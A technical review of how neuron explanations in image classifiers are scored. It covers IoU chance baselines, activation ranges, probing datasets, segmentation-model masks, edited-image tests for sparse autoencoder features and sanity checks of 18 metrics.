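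### Results by range

These are the mean scores for the last layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with ADE20K as the probing dataset.

| Explanation | IoU | Detection Accuracy, pixel form | Samples Coverage | Activation Coverage | Explanation Coverage | Label Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single concept, top 0.5% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.62 |
| Formula, top 0.5% | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
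| Formula, range 1 (lowest) | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Formula, range 2 | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.80 | 0.49 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Formula, range 3 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.64 | 0.33 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| Formula, range 4 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Formula, range 5 (highest) | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Average of the five ranges | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

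The average IoU over the five ranges is nearly twice that of the formulas for the top 0.5%. La Rosa and colleagues note that ranges 1 and 2 raise this average, and they found that many formulas in those ranges were nearly the same for every unit. These were mostly lists of colours, sometimes with a very general concept, such as "black OR blue OR grey" or "black OR blue OR sky".

They then ran the method on untrained networks, which can't have learned any concepts, and got formulas of this kind in every range. They concluded that these are default labels, which the search returns when activations are random, and called ranges with such labels "unspecialised". The next table shows how often ranges were unspecialised among 128 units of each network, and the mean IoU for each range. The DenseNet layer has no ReLU, so its activations can be negative, and those near zero fall in the middle ranges.

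| Range | ResNet-18: unspecialised | ResNet-18: IoU | DenseNet-161: unspecialised | DenseNet-161: IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93% | 0.27 | 5% | 0.14 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.15 | 60% | 0.26 |
| 3 | 1% | 0.12 | 95% | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0% | 0.10 | 30% | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0% | 0.09 | 5% | 0.11 |

In both networks, IoU is highest where the formulas are least informative. A reader who compared ranges by IoU would conclude that the ResNet's units are best explained by "black OR blue OR grey".

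Masking the unspecialised activations in range 1 still changed 9.7% of predictions, so the later layers may use weak activations that have no recognisable label.

### How much overlap chance gives

The default labels score well because a wide range overlaps with large labels by chance. Suppose a range covers 20,000 pixels in a dataset of 100,000, and an unrelated concept covers 30,000. The concept covers 30% of the dataset, so by chance it also covers about 30% of the range, or 6,000 pixels. The union is 44,000 pixels and the IoU is 0.136. For the toy unit and "tennis court", chance gives an IoU of only about 0.003. An IoU of 0.13 would therefore be no better than chance for the wide range, but about forty times chance for the toy unit.

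If the range covers a share *p* of all pixels and the label covers a share *q*, the IoU expected by chance is

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\text{chance}} = \frac{pq}{p + q - pq}$$

*Jaccard/Tanimoto similarity test and estimation methods for biological presence-absence data* (Chung, Miasojedow and colleagues, 2019) proves this for ecologists who compare where two species live. Ecologists call IoU the Jaccard coefficient.

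For a given activation range, this value rises as the label covers more of the image. When the activations are unrelated to the labels, the highest-scoring formula is therefore the one that covers the largest area, and three common colours joined by OR cover much of any photograph. This is probably why untrained networks and weak activations get the same labels.

The published scores allow a rough comparison with chance. For the formulas at the top 0.5%, Activation Coverage and Detection Accuracy together imply that an average formula covers about 0.4% of the pixels. Chance would give an IoU of about 0.002, so the reported 0.08 is roughly 35 times higher. The same calculation for range 1 requires knowing how many pixels the range covers. But if the default formulas cover about half of all pixels, chance would give an Activation Coverage of about 0.5, and the reported value is 0.54, so the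 highest IoU in the table may be barely above chance. In their appendix, La Rosa and colleagues define the average size of the active area and of the label, which would settle this, but they don't report either value.

A fixed cut-off such as Network Dissection's 0.04 has the same problem. If a range covers 20% of the pixels, an unrelated concept that covers 5% would pass the cut-off by chance.

IoU scores from different activation ranges can't be compared without a chance baseline, and few papers on neuron explanation use one. Harth's altered score subtracts part of the chance overlap, but only within each image. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) reports random IoU scores next to the best ones for a ResNet-18, and the random ones are much lower. Outside image classifiers, *Uncovering Audio-Text Alignment in Large Audio-Language Models through Cross-Modal Concept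 Neurons* (2026) compares sets of neurons and likewise reports the overlap expected from two independent random draws.

Chung and colleagues suggest subtracting the expected value from the observed one, which would be easy to do here. Their significance tests would be less useful, because they assume independent observations, while neighbouring pixels tend to share both labels and activations. Their expected value is also the chance score of one label chosen in advance, and a search that picks the best of billions of formulas will find a higher score even in random activations. A fair baseline therefore has to repeat the whole search, for example on an untrained network or on activation maps paired with the wrong images. La Rosa and colleagues did run the search on untrained networks, but they used it to identify the default labels and didn't report the IoU.

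### Do units respond to different things at different strengths?

La Rosa and colleagues also widened the range directly, from the top 0.5% of activations to the top 50%. As the range widened, colours became more common in the formulas. They take this as evidence that units recognise different concepts at different activation levels. They argue that the size of the range is not enough to explain the change, because a wider range also overlaps more with small concepts, and because objects became less common even though their average area is similar to that of colours.

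Size has a larger effect than that argument implies. Suppose a range covers 20,000 of 100,000 pixels and includes every pixel of a tennis court label that covers 1,000. The label's IoU with the range is only 0.05, while an unrelated colour that covers 9% of the dataset would get 0.066 by chance. The sums run over the whole dataset, so a label's total area matters, not its average area within an image. In Broden, the source of these labels, the average colour appears in over a hundred times as many images as the average object.

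The other comparison is more convincing. Ranges at the top and bottom of a unit's activations gave different mixtures of categories even though they were equally wide, so width can't explain the difference.

In layers with a ReLU, they also found that formulas became more specific as the activation range rose, which they call "progressive specialisation". Lower ranges matched general concepts such as buildings and sky, and higher ones matched more complex objects. Unit 455, for example, responds to streets in increasingly specific contexts. In the untrained networks, formulas stayed generic even in the highest range, which supports this finding.

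The lower ranges also tended to cover the area around the objects that the higher ranges matched. Some of this must come from enlarging the activation grid, because interpolation puts intermediate values between strong and weak ones. Every peak therefore has a ring of lower activations around it, whatever the unit responds to.

Other units match unrelated concepts in different ranges. Unit 368, for example, matches windmills, closets and amusement parks. La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units and judged about 85% of them polysemantic over the full range of activations. Mu and Andreas found 31% when they looked only at the top 0.5% of activations. The increase is hard to interpret because La Rosa and colleagues count a unit as polysemantic if any of its five formulas is unrelated to the others, a judgement they describe as subjective.

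### Choosing between explanations with six scores

Six scores reveal problems that IoU alone misses, but they often don't show which explanation is better. For the ResNet-18 at the top 0.5%, formulas have higher IoU, Detection Accuracy and Activation Coverage, while single concepts have higher Samples Coverage and Label Masking, and Explanation Coverage is tied. La Rosa and colleagues call the formulas "only slightly better", but they give no rule for combining the scores. Someone who cared most about Samples Coverage could reasonably prefer the single concepts.

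Counting wins wouldn't be a good rule either. For any one explanation, IoU can be calculated exactly from Detection Accuracy and Activation Coverage, so the formulas' three wins rest on only two independent measurements. With five ranges, each unit also has 30 scores instead of six. La Rosa and colleagues suggest that future work could weight the ranges. La Rosa and Gilpin later reported several of the scores separately for each range, for labels made by segmentation models.

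The purpose of the explanation could decide which score matters most. Someone who wants to know what a unit's activity means needs high Activation Coverage, while someone who wants to use the unit to find tennis courts also needs high Samples Coverage. Researchers would have to choose the score before seeing the results, so that they couldn't pick whichever one favours their method.

A method that does at least as well as another on all six scores may not give better explanations. The formulas for range 5 match or exceed those for the top 0.5% on every score, but range 5 is wider. A wider range overlaps more labelled pixels and images by chance, so at least part of the advantage may come from its width.

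## Who labels the pixels, and which images are used

A compositional explanation can only use words from the probing dataset's list of labels. The dataset also determines how specific those labels are and which images researchers use to check them. Researchers tend to accept all of these choices together, because few datasets have labels for individual pixels. Using a different dataset can change a unit's explanation even when the network stays the same.

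### Concepts without a label

When a unit responds to something that isn't on the list of labels, the search returns the nearest available label, usually with a low score. In their 2025 work on open-vocabulary explanations, La Rosa and Gilpin describe a ResNet-18 unit that seems to respond to shops and shop windows. Their version of ADE20K has neither label, so the search returned "trade name", with an IoU of 0.093.

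La Rosa and Gilpin's appendix allows a rough estimate of how much a longer label list helps, because it includes results for ADE20K with 150 labels and with 847. For the strongest activations (range 5), the mean IoU with human labels was 0.070 with the short list and 0.098 with the long one. The first mean covers 512 units and the second a random 50, so the difference could come from the choice of units. But they also scored both sets of units with masks that don't depend on ADE20K's list, and there the mean only rose from 0.065 to 0.071, so most of the gain probably comes from the longer list. Some of it may come simply from having more candidates to search. In ranges 1 to 4, the mean changed by at most 0.001, which suggests that only the strongest activations match things specific enough to need the extra labels.

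For weak activations, the choice of dataset matters far more than the length of the list. This table shows mean scores for 50 units of the same kind of network, using human labels from six datasets.

| Probing dataset | IoU, range 1 | Activation Coverage, range 1 | Detection Accuracy (pixel form), range 1 | IoU, range 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapillary Vistas (streets) | 0.304 | 0.652 | 0.363 | 0.053 |
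| Cityscapes (streets) | 0.294 | 0.650 | 0.353 | 0.050 |
| ADE20K, 847 labels | 0.218 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.098 |
| Pascal-Context | 0.177 | 0.247 | 0.386 | 0.077 |
| COCO-Stuff | 0.152 | 0.205 | 0.374 | 0.078 |
| Pascal VOC | 0.077 | 0.090 | 0.362 | 0.077 |

In range 1, which contains weak activations, the IoU is about 0.29 on the street scenes of Cityscapes and 0.08 on Pascal VOC. The share of labelled pixels on which the units are active stays between 0.35 and 0.39, as we would expect if range 1 covered a little over a third of all pixels regardless of their labels. The IoU differs because three labels can cover much more of a street scene. Roads, buildings and sky fill most of a street photograph, while Pascal VOC labels only 20 kinds of object and leaves everything else blank. Two studies could therefore report very different IoUs because they used different datasets, even though the network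 is just as hard to explain on both.

### Masks from a segmentation model

Labelling pixels by hand is slow and expensive, so the list of datasets is short. La Rosa and Gilpin replace the annotators with an open-vocabulary segmentation model, which accepts any list of words. The user writes the list, the model (CAT-Seg in the main experiments) produces the masks, and the search for formulas runs as before, with five activation ranges and up to three concepts.

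The model assigns each pixel exactly one word from a list. If the list contained both "animal" and "cat", either word would be correct for a cat's pixels, but the model could assign only one. Users therefore split their words into several lists, such as whole birds, parts of birds and coloured parts, and the model labels the images once for each list. Masks from different lists can overlap, so the search can still combine them with AND.

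To test how this substitution affects the explanations, La Rosa and Gilpin explained all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, with ADE20K as the probing dataset. They compared human masks, CAT-Seg's masks for the same 150 words, and masks from Mask2Former, a segmentation model whose fixed vocabulary comes from another dataset, COCO. The last column shows how many labels the explanations from human masks share with those from open-vocabulary masks.

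| Range | IoU, human masks | IoU, fixed vocabulary | IoU, open vocabulary | Labels in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.219 | 0.215 | 0.212 | 86% |
| 2 | 0.132 | 0.130 | 0.130 | 91% |
| 3 | 0.102 | 0.106 | 0.105 | 82% |
| 4 | 0.083 | 0.090 | 0.090 | 70% |
| 5 (highest) | 0.070 | 0.065 | 0.079 | 56% |

(The table in the paper's main text repeats the open-vocabulary scores of range 2 in the row for range 3. The value here comes from the appendix.)

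The other scores are also close. In range 5, the pixel form of Detection Accuracy is 0.137 with human masks, 0.109 with the fixed vocabulary and 0.139 with the open one. La Rosa and Gilpin conclude that the explanations do not get significantly worse when a model supplies the masks.

That conclusion is fair for average scores on this dataset, but the last column of the table is more worrying. In the highest range, which most studies use, the two sets of masks give nearly the same mean IoU, but 44% of the labels differ. Someone who compared only the averages would think the methods had found the same thing.

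Some disagreements are errors by the segmentation model, which often labels vertical tanks as arcade machines. Others are closer to differences in wording. For one unit, the human masks gave "CD player" and the model's masks gave "video player", probably for the same kind of box. To see how common this was, La Rosa and Gilpin looked up the mismatched concepts in WordNet, merged those with a reasonably specific shared category, and repeated the segmentation with the merged list. Three rounds reduced the list from 150 concepts to 101. They then checked how often the remaining mismatched concepts appeared in the same images.

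| Type of disagreement | Share of concepts |
|---|---|
| A shared category in WordNet removes it | 4% |
| The concepts appear together in more than 75% of the images | 8% |
| They appear together in more than 50% | 17% |
| They rarely or never appear together | 19% |

These shares add up to 48%, not 44%, so the base must differ slightly from the one used for the overlap. Only the first two rows, 12% of the concepts, count as differences in granularity, such as between "mountain" and "hill". In the last row, the two explanations point to entirely different images. La Rosa and Gilpin inspected such cases and found that the images shared a visual pattern that no word on the list describes, so each search returned a different substitute. Better masks wouldn't help with these units, because the list would still lack a word for the pattern.

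### When the masks are wrong

The open-vocabulary score of 0.079 and the human score of 0.070 measure agreement with different masks. The higher score may not be an improvement, because a unit's activations can match a mask even where the mask is wrong.

The toy unit is active on 200 of the 1,000 tennis court pixels and has 500 active pixels in total, so its IoU with correct masks is 0.154. Suppose a segmentation model also labels 200 pixels of a gym floor as "tennis court", and the unit is active on 150 of them. The label now covers 1,200 pixels, of which 350 are active, and the IoU rises to 350/1,350, or 0.259. The score rises because the unit and the segmentation model both mistake the gym floor's painted lines for a tennis court's. Labeling errors unrelated to the unit would usually lower the score. The net effect therefore depends on how similar the classifier's mistakes are to the segmentation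 model's, which the IoU doesn't measure.

One could measure this by finding formulas with the model's masks and then scoring them on human masks of the same images. The formulas would have to describe the unit using concepts that people had labelled, and shared mistakes would lower their scores.

A more predictable error occurs because the model must give every pixel a word, even when the list has no word for the object. The effect is clear on Pascal VOC, where human annotators left most of the background blank. With the same images and words, CAT-Seg's masks raise the mean IoU in range 1 from 0.077 to 0.189 and lower it in range 5 from 0.077 to 0.051, probably because the model spreads the 20 object labels over walls, grass and sky. The larger masks overlap more with weak, widespread activations by chance, but they describe the strong ones less accurately. La Rosa and Gilpin call the results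 comparable across all models and datasets, which doesn't fit this case well.

They recommend adding filler words such as "background" and "other", and having the search ignore the masks for those words. This only works if the segmentation model learned to use such words in training. The models also have trouble with patterns and other abstract concepts, since most were trained on fixed phrases such as "a photo of a" followed by the name of an object.

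The choice of model also affects the scores. On ADE20K, La Rosa and Gilpin tried five open-vocabulary models, and the mean IoU in range 5 varied from 0.064 to 0.082. This spread is twice the difference between the scores for CAT-Seg's masks and the human ones. Two papers that used different models therefore couldn't compare their scores at this level of precision, though La Rosa and Gilpin may be right that the quality of the framework doesn't strictly depend on the model.

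Unlike human masks, the open list can be extended when words are missing. For the shop unit, La Rosa and Gilpin added the missing words, segmented the images again and got an explanation with a higher IoU. They argue that such refinement can't produce an unfaithful explanation, because the search will ignore a new word that fits the unit less well than the old ones. That protects against bad suggestions, but if many words are tried on the same images, one may fit by accident, so scoring the final list on fresh images would be safer. A new word also takes pixels from the masks of other words in its list, so a formula's score can change even if its own words stay the same.

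### The same unit on different photographs

A unit's explanation can also depend on which images are in the probing dataset. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, ran Network Dissection twice on a scene classifier, once with the ADE20K images from Broden and once with the Pascal images. The two runs gave very different labels to 60 of 123 units.

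| Unit | Label on ADE20K | Label on Pascal | IoU on ADE20K | IoU on Pascal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant | potted plant | 0.082 | 0.194 |
| 435 | runway | airplane | 0.071 | 0.189 |
| 185 | chair | horse | 0.077 | 0.153 |
| 239 | pool table | horse | 0.069 | 0.171 |
| 257 | tent | bus | 0.042 | 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table | TV | 0.193 | 0.086 |

Only the first two units have closely related labels. Ramaswamy and colleagues consider whether units with unrelated labels might be polysemantic, responding to both pool tables and horses, for example. They doubt it because a unit's score for the other dataset's label was usually below 0.04.

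This argument is weaker than it looks, since a rare concept can't score well on any unit. If a unit is active on 0.5% of all pixels and a concept covers a smaller share *q*, then

$$\mathrm{IoU} \le \frac{q}{0.005}$$

If a unit is active on 0.5% of a dataset's pixels, a concept must cover at least 0.02% of the pixels, or one in 5,000, to reach an IoU of 0.04. Suppose the unit is active on 500 pixels in each of two datasets of 100,000 pixels, including half of the horse pixels. If the first dataset contains 500 horse pixels, the IoU is 250/750, or 0.33. If the second contains ten, it is 5/505, or 0.01. The unit responds to horses in the same way in both, but it would be labeled "horse" only in the first.

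Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that such differences in frequency caused many of the changes they found. Dogs, for example, appear in 12.0% of the Pascal images and 0.5% of the ADE20K images. The threshold also changes with the dataset, because it marks the top 0.5% of a unit's activations on the images the researcher supplies. A response that counts as active on one dataset may therefore be too weak to count on another.

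Ramaswamy and colleagues also found this problem with TCAV, which doesn't use IoU. TCAV represents a concept as a direction in a layer's activation space, chosen to separate images with the concept from images without it. For 32 concepts common to both datasets, the directions learned from ADE20K and from Pascal had a mean cosine similarity of only about 0.08, where 1 would mean the same direction. Most of these directions still separated the images of their own dataset well.

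They advise using a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data. For a scene classifier, this favours ADE20K's scenes. A researcher choosing by IoU would often pick Pascal instead, because it scores higher for nine of the ten units they list.

They also advise against using labels that are harder to learn than the classes they are meant to explain. If a network recognises bathrooms more easily than toilets, it may not rely on toilets to do so. They measured prediction quality with a score that corrects for how common each label is, and found a median of 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes. But the figure for the classes describes the scene classifier itself, while the figure for the concepts comes from simple predictors attached to another network, trained on ImageNet. A small object might be hard for such a predictor to find in a whole photograph but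 easy for a unit to locate.

### "Pool table" in a bird classifier

La Rosa and Gilpin's second experiment includes an extreme mismatch between training and probing images. It uses the bird-species classifier mentioned earlier, a ResNet-50 trained on CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. The experiment treats CUB as having no human masks of the relevant concepts, so a researcher who insisted on human masks would have to show the network other images. La Rosa and Gilpin tried this with ADE20K. In the highest range, the best-aligned concepts included "car", with an IoU of 0.22, and "pool table", with 0.328.

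The second score is more than four times the same network's mean of 0.077 with open-vocabulary masks on bird photographs. By IoU alone, "pool table" would be one of the most reliable explanations in the study, even though the network's task never involves pool tables.

On ADE20K, the unit's strongest activations coincide with pool tables fairly well. But "strongest" is relative to the probing images, because the method sorts whatever activations they produce into five ranges, with the highest in range 5. Suppose a unit responds to smooth green plumage and reaches 20 on some parrots. On photographs of rooms and streets, it might never exceed 6, and the closest thing to green plumage might be the cloth on a pool table. Range 5 would then contain activations that would be weak for birds, and the search would return "pool table". That explanation would correctly describe the unit's response to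 these photographs but would be misleading about its role in the network's actual task.

La Rosa and Gilpin call such labels hallucinations of the probed network, but some may reflect responses left over from earlier training. They mention that the network was trained on other images before it was trained on birds. If these came from ImageNet, as is common, their classes included pool tables, and a unit could have kept part of its response to them. Comparing the unit's raw activations on pool tables and on birds would help distinguish a leftover response from a weak one, and it requires no new labels.

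The word list for the bird photographs is based on the categories in CUB's annotations and covers species, colours, shapes, parts and patterns. It was refined over several rounds, and the ADE20K words were added for backgrounds. The fixed-vocabulary model had few relevant words beyond "bird" and "animal", so part of the open method's higher IoU must come from its longer word list, which was adjusted to CAT-Seg. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the list from the effect of mask quality.

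### Three ratings from 100 people

La Rosa and Gilpin also recruited 100 people with experience in AI evaluation tasks, and excluded three who finished suspiciously fast. Participants saw images with everything hidden except the regions where a unit's activation was in its highest range. They rated how many of an explanation's concepts met a criterion, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). The criteria were alignment (the concept appeared in the visible regions), precision (it had the right level of detail), and relevance (it would help to tell the network's classes apart).

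| Network | Masks | Alignment | Precision | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | Human | 3.53 | 2.98 | 3.13 |
| Scenes | Fixed vocabulary | 3.10 | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Scenes | Open vocabulary | 3.53 | 3.19 | 3.34 |
| Birds | Human, on ADE20K images | 3.17 | 3.08 | 1.51 |
| Birds | Fixed vocabulary | 3.83 | 3.22 | 2.59 |
| Birds | Open vocabulary | 3.32 | 3.27 | 4.30 |

For scenes, human and open-vocabulary masks do about equally well, in line with their similar scores. For birds, the fixed vocabulary has the highest alignment, because "bird" is true of every photograph. La Rosa and Gilpin think that participants found it hard to give such a label a low rating, even when only a wing or a head was visible. People also tend to rate single-concept explanations towards one end of the scale, since the concept either fits or doesn't.

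The big difference is in relevance, and it reflects the lists of words more than the units. "Pool table" can't help anyone distinguish bird species, while almost any bird colour could, so an explanation that named the wrong colour might still have earned a high relevance rating. This criterion does penalise "pool table", which the IoU didn't, but it doesn't test whether an explanation is correct.

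Each average in the table also covers only six or seven explanations, because the questionnaire had 60 questions for each network, divided among three methods and three criteria. Each method explained different units. With 97 raters, the averages for those explanations are quite precise, but they don't show how the methods would compare on other units.

### Changing one thing in the image

A match between a unit and a label is always a correlation over a particular set of images. A unit that responds to bird baths may match "bird" well if every bird bath in the images has a bird in it. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by changing one attribute of an image and keeping the rest the same.

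Klotz and colleagues study the features of sparse autoencoders instead of single units. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that rewrites another network's activations as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for one thing, even where the original units are polysemantic. Klotz and colleagues trained autoencoders with between 128 and 4,096 features on the outputs of two image models, CLIP and DINOv2.

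In the first step, they look for features that match human labels for whole images, either 312 bird attributes from CUB or 80 kinds of object from COCO. A feature counts as active on an image if its value is above zero. The score is F1, which ranks single features in the same order as an IoU that counts images instead of pixels:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \mathrm{IoU}}{1 + \mathrm{IoU}}$$

One label can also match up to three features joined by OR, whereas compositional explanations match several concepts to one unit. More features mean more chances of an accidental match, and larger untrained autoencoders did score higher. Klotz and colleagues therefore subtract the score that an untrained autoencoder of the same size gets under the same matching procedure. IoU scores usually lack this kind of chance baseline.

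In the second step, an image-editing model creates pairs of images. For birds, it changes one attribute, for example from a solid breast to a spotted one, and for COCO it removes one kind of object. If the matched features really encode the attribute, those for "spotted" should switch on and those for "solid" should switch off. The score is

$$\mathrm{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

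where each Δ is the average change, over all pairs, in whether at least one matched feature is active. Suppose the features for the added attribute switch on in 30 of 100 pairs and off in five, while those for the removed attribute switch off in 20 and never on. The score is then 0.25 + 0.20, or 0.45. For COCO, where nothing is added, only the second term counts.

A good match between a label and a feature often failed to predict the response to edits. In one common type of autoencoder, with CLIP and bird photographs, the match kept improving as the number of features grew to 2,048, while the response to edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Across all autoencoder types and sizes, the match and response scores correlated positively for birds. For COCO, the correlation was near zero when labels could match several features and negative when they could match only one.

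One of the failures resembles the toy unit. The feature that best matched "sports ball" was most active on four tennis-related images, one of which showed no ball. The feature probably responds to tennis in general, which COCO doesn't label. Removing the ball from the other three images would show whether the feature depends on the ball.

Other mismatches came from the labels. The features matched to "striped breast" responded to birds with visibly striped breasts, but annotators had labelled at least one of these birds wrongly. Those matched to "orange upperparts" responded to birds with orange undersides, so they seem to encode the colour but not its position. For "purple underparts", none of the top four images had the attribute, which very few birds in the dataset have. A low score could therefore come from an annotation error, a label that is more specific than the feature, or too few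 examples to learn from.

The edited images also contain errors. Klotz and colleagues checked by hand the 2,504 COCO pairs that an automatic classifier had accepted, and rejected 36% of them, mostly because part of the object was still there. For the birds, they reviewed mainly the pairs that the classifier had flagged, and estimate that about 10% of the others are faulty. They also measured how often a feature changed when the attribute it was matched to had not been deliberately edited, and found rates of 12% for COCO and 21% for birds. They consider these rates low, but 21% is high for attributes that were supposed to stay the same. The changes could come from unintended edits or from features that respond to more than their label.

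The procedure is not specific to autoencoders, so researchers could also apply it to the units of an image classifier. Removing the tennis court from a photograph and checking whether the unit stops activating would test the label "tennis court" more directly than any overlap score, though it would still only test concepts that someone had thought to write down.

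## Eighteen metrics put to two sanity checks

One way to test a metric is to corrupt the labels of a correct explanation and check whether its score falls. Oikarinen and colleagues did this with 18 metrics in 2025. In one test they deleted half the labels, and in the other they added the label to images that lack the concept. Both changes make the explanation worse, so a usable metric should give it a lower score each time. Most of the 18 metrics failed at least one test.

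### Two lists of numbers

To compare the metrics, they first wrote almost every existing evaluation in the same form. One list, *a*, holds the unit's activation on each input, and the other, *c*, holds the concept's label on each input. The score of metric *M* is a function of the two lists:

$$\text{score} = s_M(a, c)$$

An input can be an image, a pixel or a word. A label is usually 0 or 1 but can be a probability, such as the share of raters who saw the concept in the image.

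In this form, 19 earlier studies differ in four choices: the metric, the source of the labels, the granularity (whole images, pixels or words) and the probing dataset. Network Dissection and the compositional methods all use IoU, existing labels and pixels. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the activation range as a setting of the metric, but it should probably be listed as a separate choice, since the mean IoU for one ResNet-18 layer varied from 0.09 to 0.27 depending on the range.

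Neither list records the unit's effect on the network's output, which Oikarinen and colleagues say may be the framework's most significant limitation.

### Scoring on images the search has not seen

They also require the images used to evaluate an explanation to be different from the images used to find it. Mu and Andreas didn't do this, and neither did La Rosa and colleagues, who compute the IoU over the same dataset they search.

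How much this matters depends on how many explanations the search can choose from. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, derive a limit on the difference between a score on the probing images and the true score over all images of that kind. For IoU, with *K* candidate explanations, the difference is, with probability 1 − δ, at most

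$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2K/\delta)}{2n}}$$

where *n* is the number of inputs that are active, labelled or both. Suppose *n* is 1,000 and δ is 0.05. With Mu and Andreas's 1,105 single concepts, the limit is 0.073. With their 12 billion formulas of length 3, it is 0.116, which is more than the mean IoU of 0.08 that La Rosa and colleagues report for such formulas.

This is a worst case. The real error is probably much smaller, because many of the formulas are nearly identical and, as Yan and colleagues note, their limit doesn't account for relations between concepts. But the limit also assumes independent inputs, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so a dataset with millions of pixels is equivalent to one with far fewer independent inputs.

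Yan and colleagues also propose a check for researchers who have no spare images. They draw 100 new datasets from the original, each the same size as the original and allowing repeats, and run the search on each. They then report the most frequent concepts, starting with the most common and adding more until they account for at least 95 runs. If a unit gets "butcher's shop" in 50 runs and "rubble" in 45, they report both. This measures how much the answer depends on the particular photographs, but it can't reveal a bias that all the photographs share.

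Some newer work does use separate images. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026), a method for labelling units, computes its scores on held-out test sets.

### A unit that responds to pets

Oikarinen and colleagues introduce their tests with an invented unit that is active only on pets. In a dataset of six photographs, the unit is active on two dogs and a cat, but not on a bear, a monkey or a flamingo. Recall here is the share of active images that carry the label, and precision is the share of labelled images that are active.

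| Explanation | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Pet" is the correct explanation, but "animal" has the same recall, and "dog" and "cat" have the same precision. Only IoU is higher for "pet" than for the other three concepts.

### Deleting labels and adding them

The two tests imitate these errors without a list of narrower and broader concepts. The Missing Labels test deletes each label with probability one half, which makes the explanation too specific. The Extra Labels test adds the label to random inputs until about twice as many have it, which makes the explanation too general.

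Both errors are common in practice. If a unit responds to horses and dogs, the explanation "horse" has missing labels. If a unit responds only to flying birds, the explanation "bird" has extra labels.

"Tennis court" covers 1,000 of the toy unit's 100,000 pixels, including 200 of its 500 active pixels. This table gives the expected scores after each change.

| Metric | Original labels | Half deleted | Doubled at random |
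|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 0.400 | 0.200 | 0.406 |
| Precision | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.102 |
| IoU | 0.154 | 0.111 | 0.088 |
| Accuracy | 0.989 | 0.992 | 0.979 |
| AUC | 0.696 | 0.598 | 0.694 |
| Correlation | 0.278 | 0.196 | 0.195 |

Recall rises slightly when the number of labels doubles, because a few of the new labels fall on active pixels. Precision doesn't change when half the labels are removed, because active and inactive pixels lose labels at the same rate. Accuracy improves under the same removal, because 800 of the 1,000 labelled pixels were inactive, and removing the label from an inactive pixel turns a disagreement into an agreement.

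Oikarinen and colleagues rescale every metric to run from 0 to 1 and calculate the share of units whose score falls by more than 0.001 in each test. A metric passes if this share is above 90% on both tests, for real units and for simulated units that match their concept perfectly.

### Which metrics pass

The real units come from eight settings, including final and hidden layers of image classifiers, language models, and networks trained to output named bird attributes. The percentages are averages over all eight.

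| Metric | Definition | Score falls: Missing Labels | Score falls: Extra Labels | Passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Pearson correlation between activations and labels | 99.4% | 99.9% | Yes |
| Cosine similarity | Like correlation, but without subtracting the means | 99.5% | 99.3% | Yes |
| AUPRC | Area under the curve of precision against recall, as the cut-off on the label value varies | 95.6% | 99.5% | Yes |
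| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 93.7% | 99.8% | Yes |
| IoU | Inputs both active and labelled, divided by those that are either | 93.6% | 99.8% | Yes |
| Recall | Share of active inputs that are labelled | 98.7% | 0.0% | No |
| Balanced accuracy | Mean of the accuracies on active and on inactive inputs | 98.7% | 53.7% | No |
| AUC | Chance that a random active input has a higher label value than a random inactive one | 95.0% | 59.2% | No |
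| Correlation, top-and-random | Correlation on a sample in which half the inputs are highly activating | 87.8% | 60.3% | No |
| Precision | Share of labelled inputs that are active | 45.7% | 99.8% | No |
| Inverse balanced accuracy | Mean of the accuracies on labelled and on unlabelled inputs | 64.2% | 99.5% | No |
| Inverse AUC | Chance that a random labelled input has a higher activation than a random unlabelled one | 52.8% | 100.0% | No |
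| Mean activation difference | Mean activation on labelled inputs minus the mean on the rest | 59.8% | 99.3% | No |
| Accuracy | Share of inputs on which activity and label agree | 23.8% | 70.4% | No |
| Spearman correlation | Correlation between ranks instead of values | 64.1% | 49.2% | No |
| Spearman, top-and-random | The same, on a sample in which half the inputs are highly activating | 80.0% | 59.8% | No |
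| WPMI | Log of the label value on active inputs, minus a penalty for common labels | 95.9% | 58.8% | Borderline |
| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with activations and labels swapped | 99.2% | 95.6% | Borderline |

WPMI passes with only some settings of its penalty. Inverse AUPRC passes on the real units but fails on simulated units whose concept appears in about half of the inputs.

IoU's result is weaker than it looks in the table. The project page of Oikarinen and colleagues describes a stricter rule that requires a metric to reach 90% in each setting. IoU and F1 fail it because deleting labels lowered their scores for only 56.8% of the final-layer units of a ResNet-18 trained on Places365. AUPRC also fails in that setting, with 84.4%. Only correlation and cosine similarity reach 90% in every setting.

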